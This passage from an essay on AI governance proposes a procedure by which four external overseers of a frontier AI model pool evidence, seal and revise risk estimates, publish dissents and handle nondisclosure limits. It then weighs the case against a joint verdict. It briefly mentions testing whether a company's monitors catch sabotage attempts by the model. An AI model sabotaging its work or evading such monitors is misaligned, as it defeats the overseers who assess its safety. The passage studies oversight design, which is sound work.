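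Panelists could also serve as individuals, as the EU's experts do. That gives them some freedom from their employers, but an institute could then disown the result by saying that its scientist spoke only for herself. If the verdict must carry the institute's authority, the institute has to accept the procedure in advance, including the possibility of being outvoted.

### Secrets and deadlines

Exchanging evidence is the most valuable part of the procedure and the hardest to arrange, because contracts may forbid overseers from sharing their findings. For example, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post about the evaluation.

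The simplest solution is for the company to sign one agreement that lets all four overseers share evidence with each other and with the facilitator. A government could make this a condition of accepting the verdict. If the company refuses, an overseer might still be able to say how strong its evidence is. For example, D could say that evidence it can't describe multiplied its estimate of the odds of failure by 8. If the others believed D and hadn't already counted the same evidence, A's estimate would rise from 1% to about 7%, B's from 2% to about 14% and C's from 3% to about 20%.

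They would have to trust D's account, which is a lot to ask of competitors. A facilitator with access to the evidence could check that it exists and that D has described its importance fairly. This is similar to the EU's use of a rapporteur and has the same weakness, because most of the panel would rely on someone else's reading of the evidence.

If the overseers still have unequal access, the verdict should list what each one saw. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". If all four overseers had that right, readers could at least tell whether an estimate was based on months of records or on a summary.

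The overseers can save time by writing the question and setting the rule before the model exists. The rest could take ten working days, which is about as long as the AI Office has to handle an alert. The overseers would seal their estimates on the first day and read each other's on the second. They would then have until the seventh to exchange written evidence and hold one or two calls, before revising their estimates on the eighth and publishing on the tenth. The schedule would slip if D's evidence required a new test, and a company that can't wait for that test should expect the panel to take its absence into account.

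If there is no time for discussion, the facilitator can publish the average of the sealed estimates and label it provisional. Skipping discussion would probably hurt AI overseers more than it would have hurt Graefe and Armstrong's students, because the overseers have more private evidence to exchange.

Secrecy also conflicts with public accountability. Overseers may be more honest if what they say stays secret, but voters are entitled to know how a government institute judged a dangerous system. The EU publishes its panelists' names and declarations of interest and the panel's opinions, except where that would reveal trade secrets or harm the Union's strategic interests. The regulation does not list individual votes among the things to publish.

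For a panel of four, a reasonable compromise would be to publish the final estimates with names and the first estimates as an unlabeled list. Readers would see how much the panel's estimates had changed, but could not always tell who had changed theirs. The facilitator would keep the full record for a court or parliamentary committee. Dissents should carry names, because readers can assess a warning more easily if they know who gave it and what they had access to.

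### The case against a joint verdict

When four overseers report separately, the public has four chances to learn of a danger. A joint procedure has one facilitator, one question and one publication date, so a company or government that wants to influence the outcome needs to apply pressure in fewer places. If the question leaves out the hazard that matters, all four overseers may spend their time on the wrong thing.

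A joint verdict can also leave nobody responsible. Each overseer can say that it followed the rule, and the company can say that four independent bodies approved its system. If the verdict is wrong, each institution loses less credibility than it would have by giving the same answer alone, so each has less incentive to examine the system carefully.

The overseers may not have judged the same system. OpenAI's four assessors, for example, have different tasks and different access. If such a group gave a 3% risk for the whole model, most of that estimate would come from guesses about parts that some or all of them had never examined.

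Publishing dissents and both rounds of estimates addresses some of this, but only for people who read beyond the headline figure, and ministers and journalists will repeat the 3%.

A government could instead ask the overseers to submit sealed estimates on the same question, publish their own reports and stop there. It would get comparable numbers and would itself have to take responsibility for the decision. The drawback is that D's evidence might reach the others too late or not at all, and the government could then give more weight to three reassuring reports than to D's, which contained the evidence that mattered.

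Exchanging evidence is therefore worthwhile even without a joint verdict. The overseers could complete all six steps and publish their estimates, and the government could apply its own limit. They should sign a joint verdict only on a question each of them has investigated, such as whether the company's monitors catch a stated share of sabotage attempts. Until overseers have much broader access, separate signed judgments would be more honest on the safety of the system as a whole.
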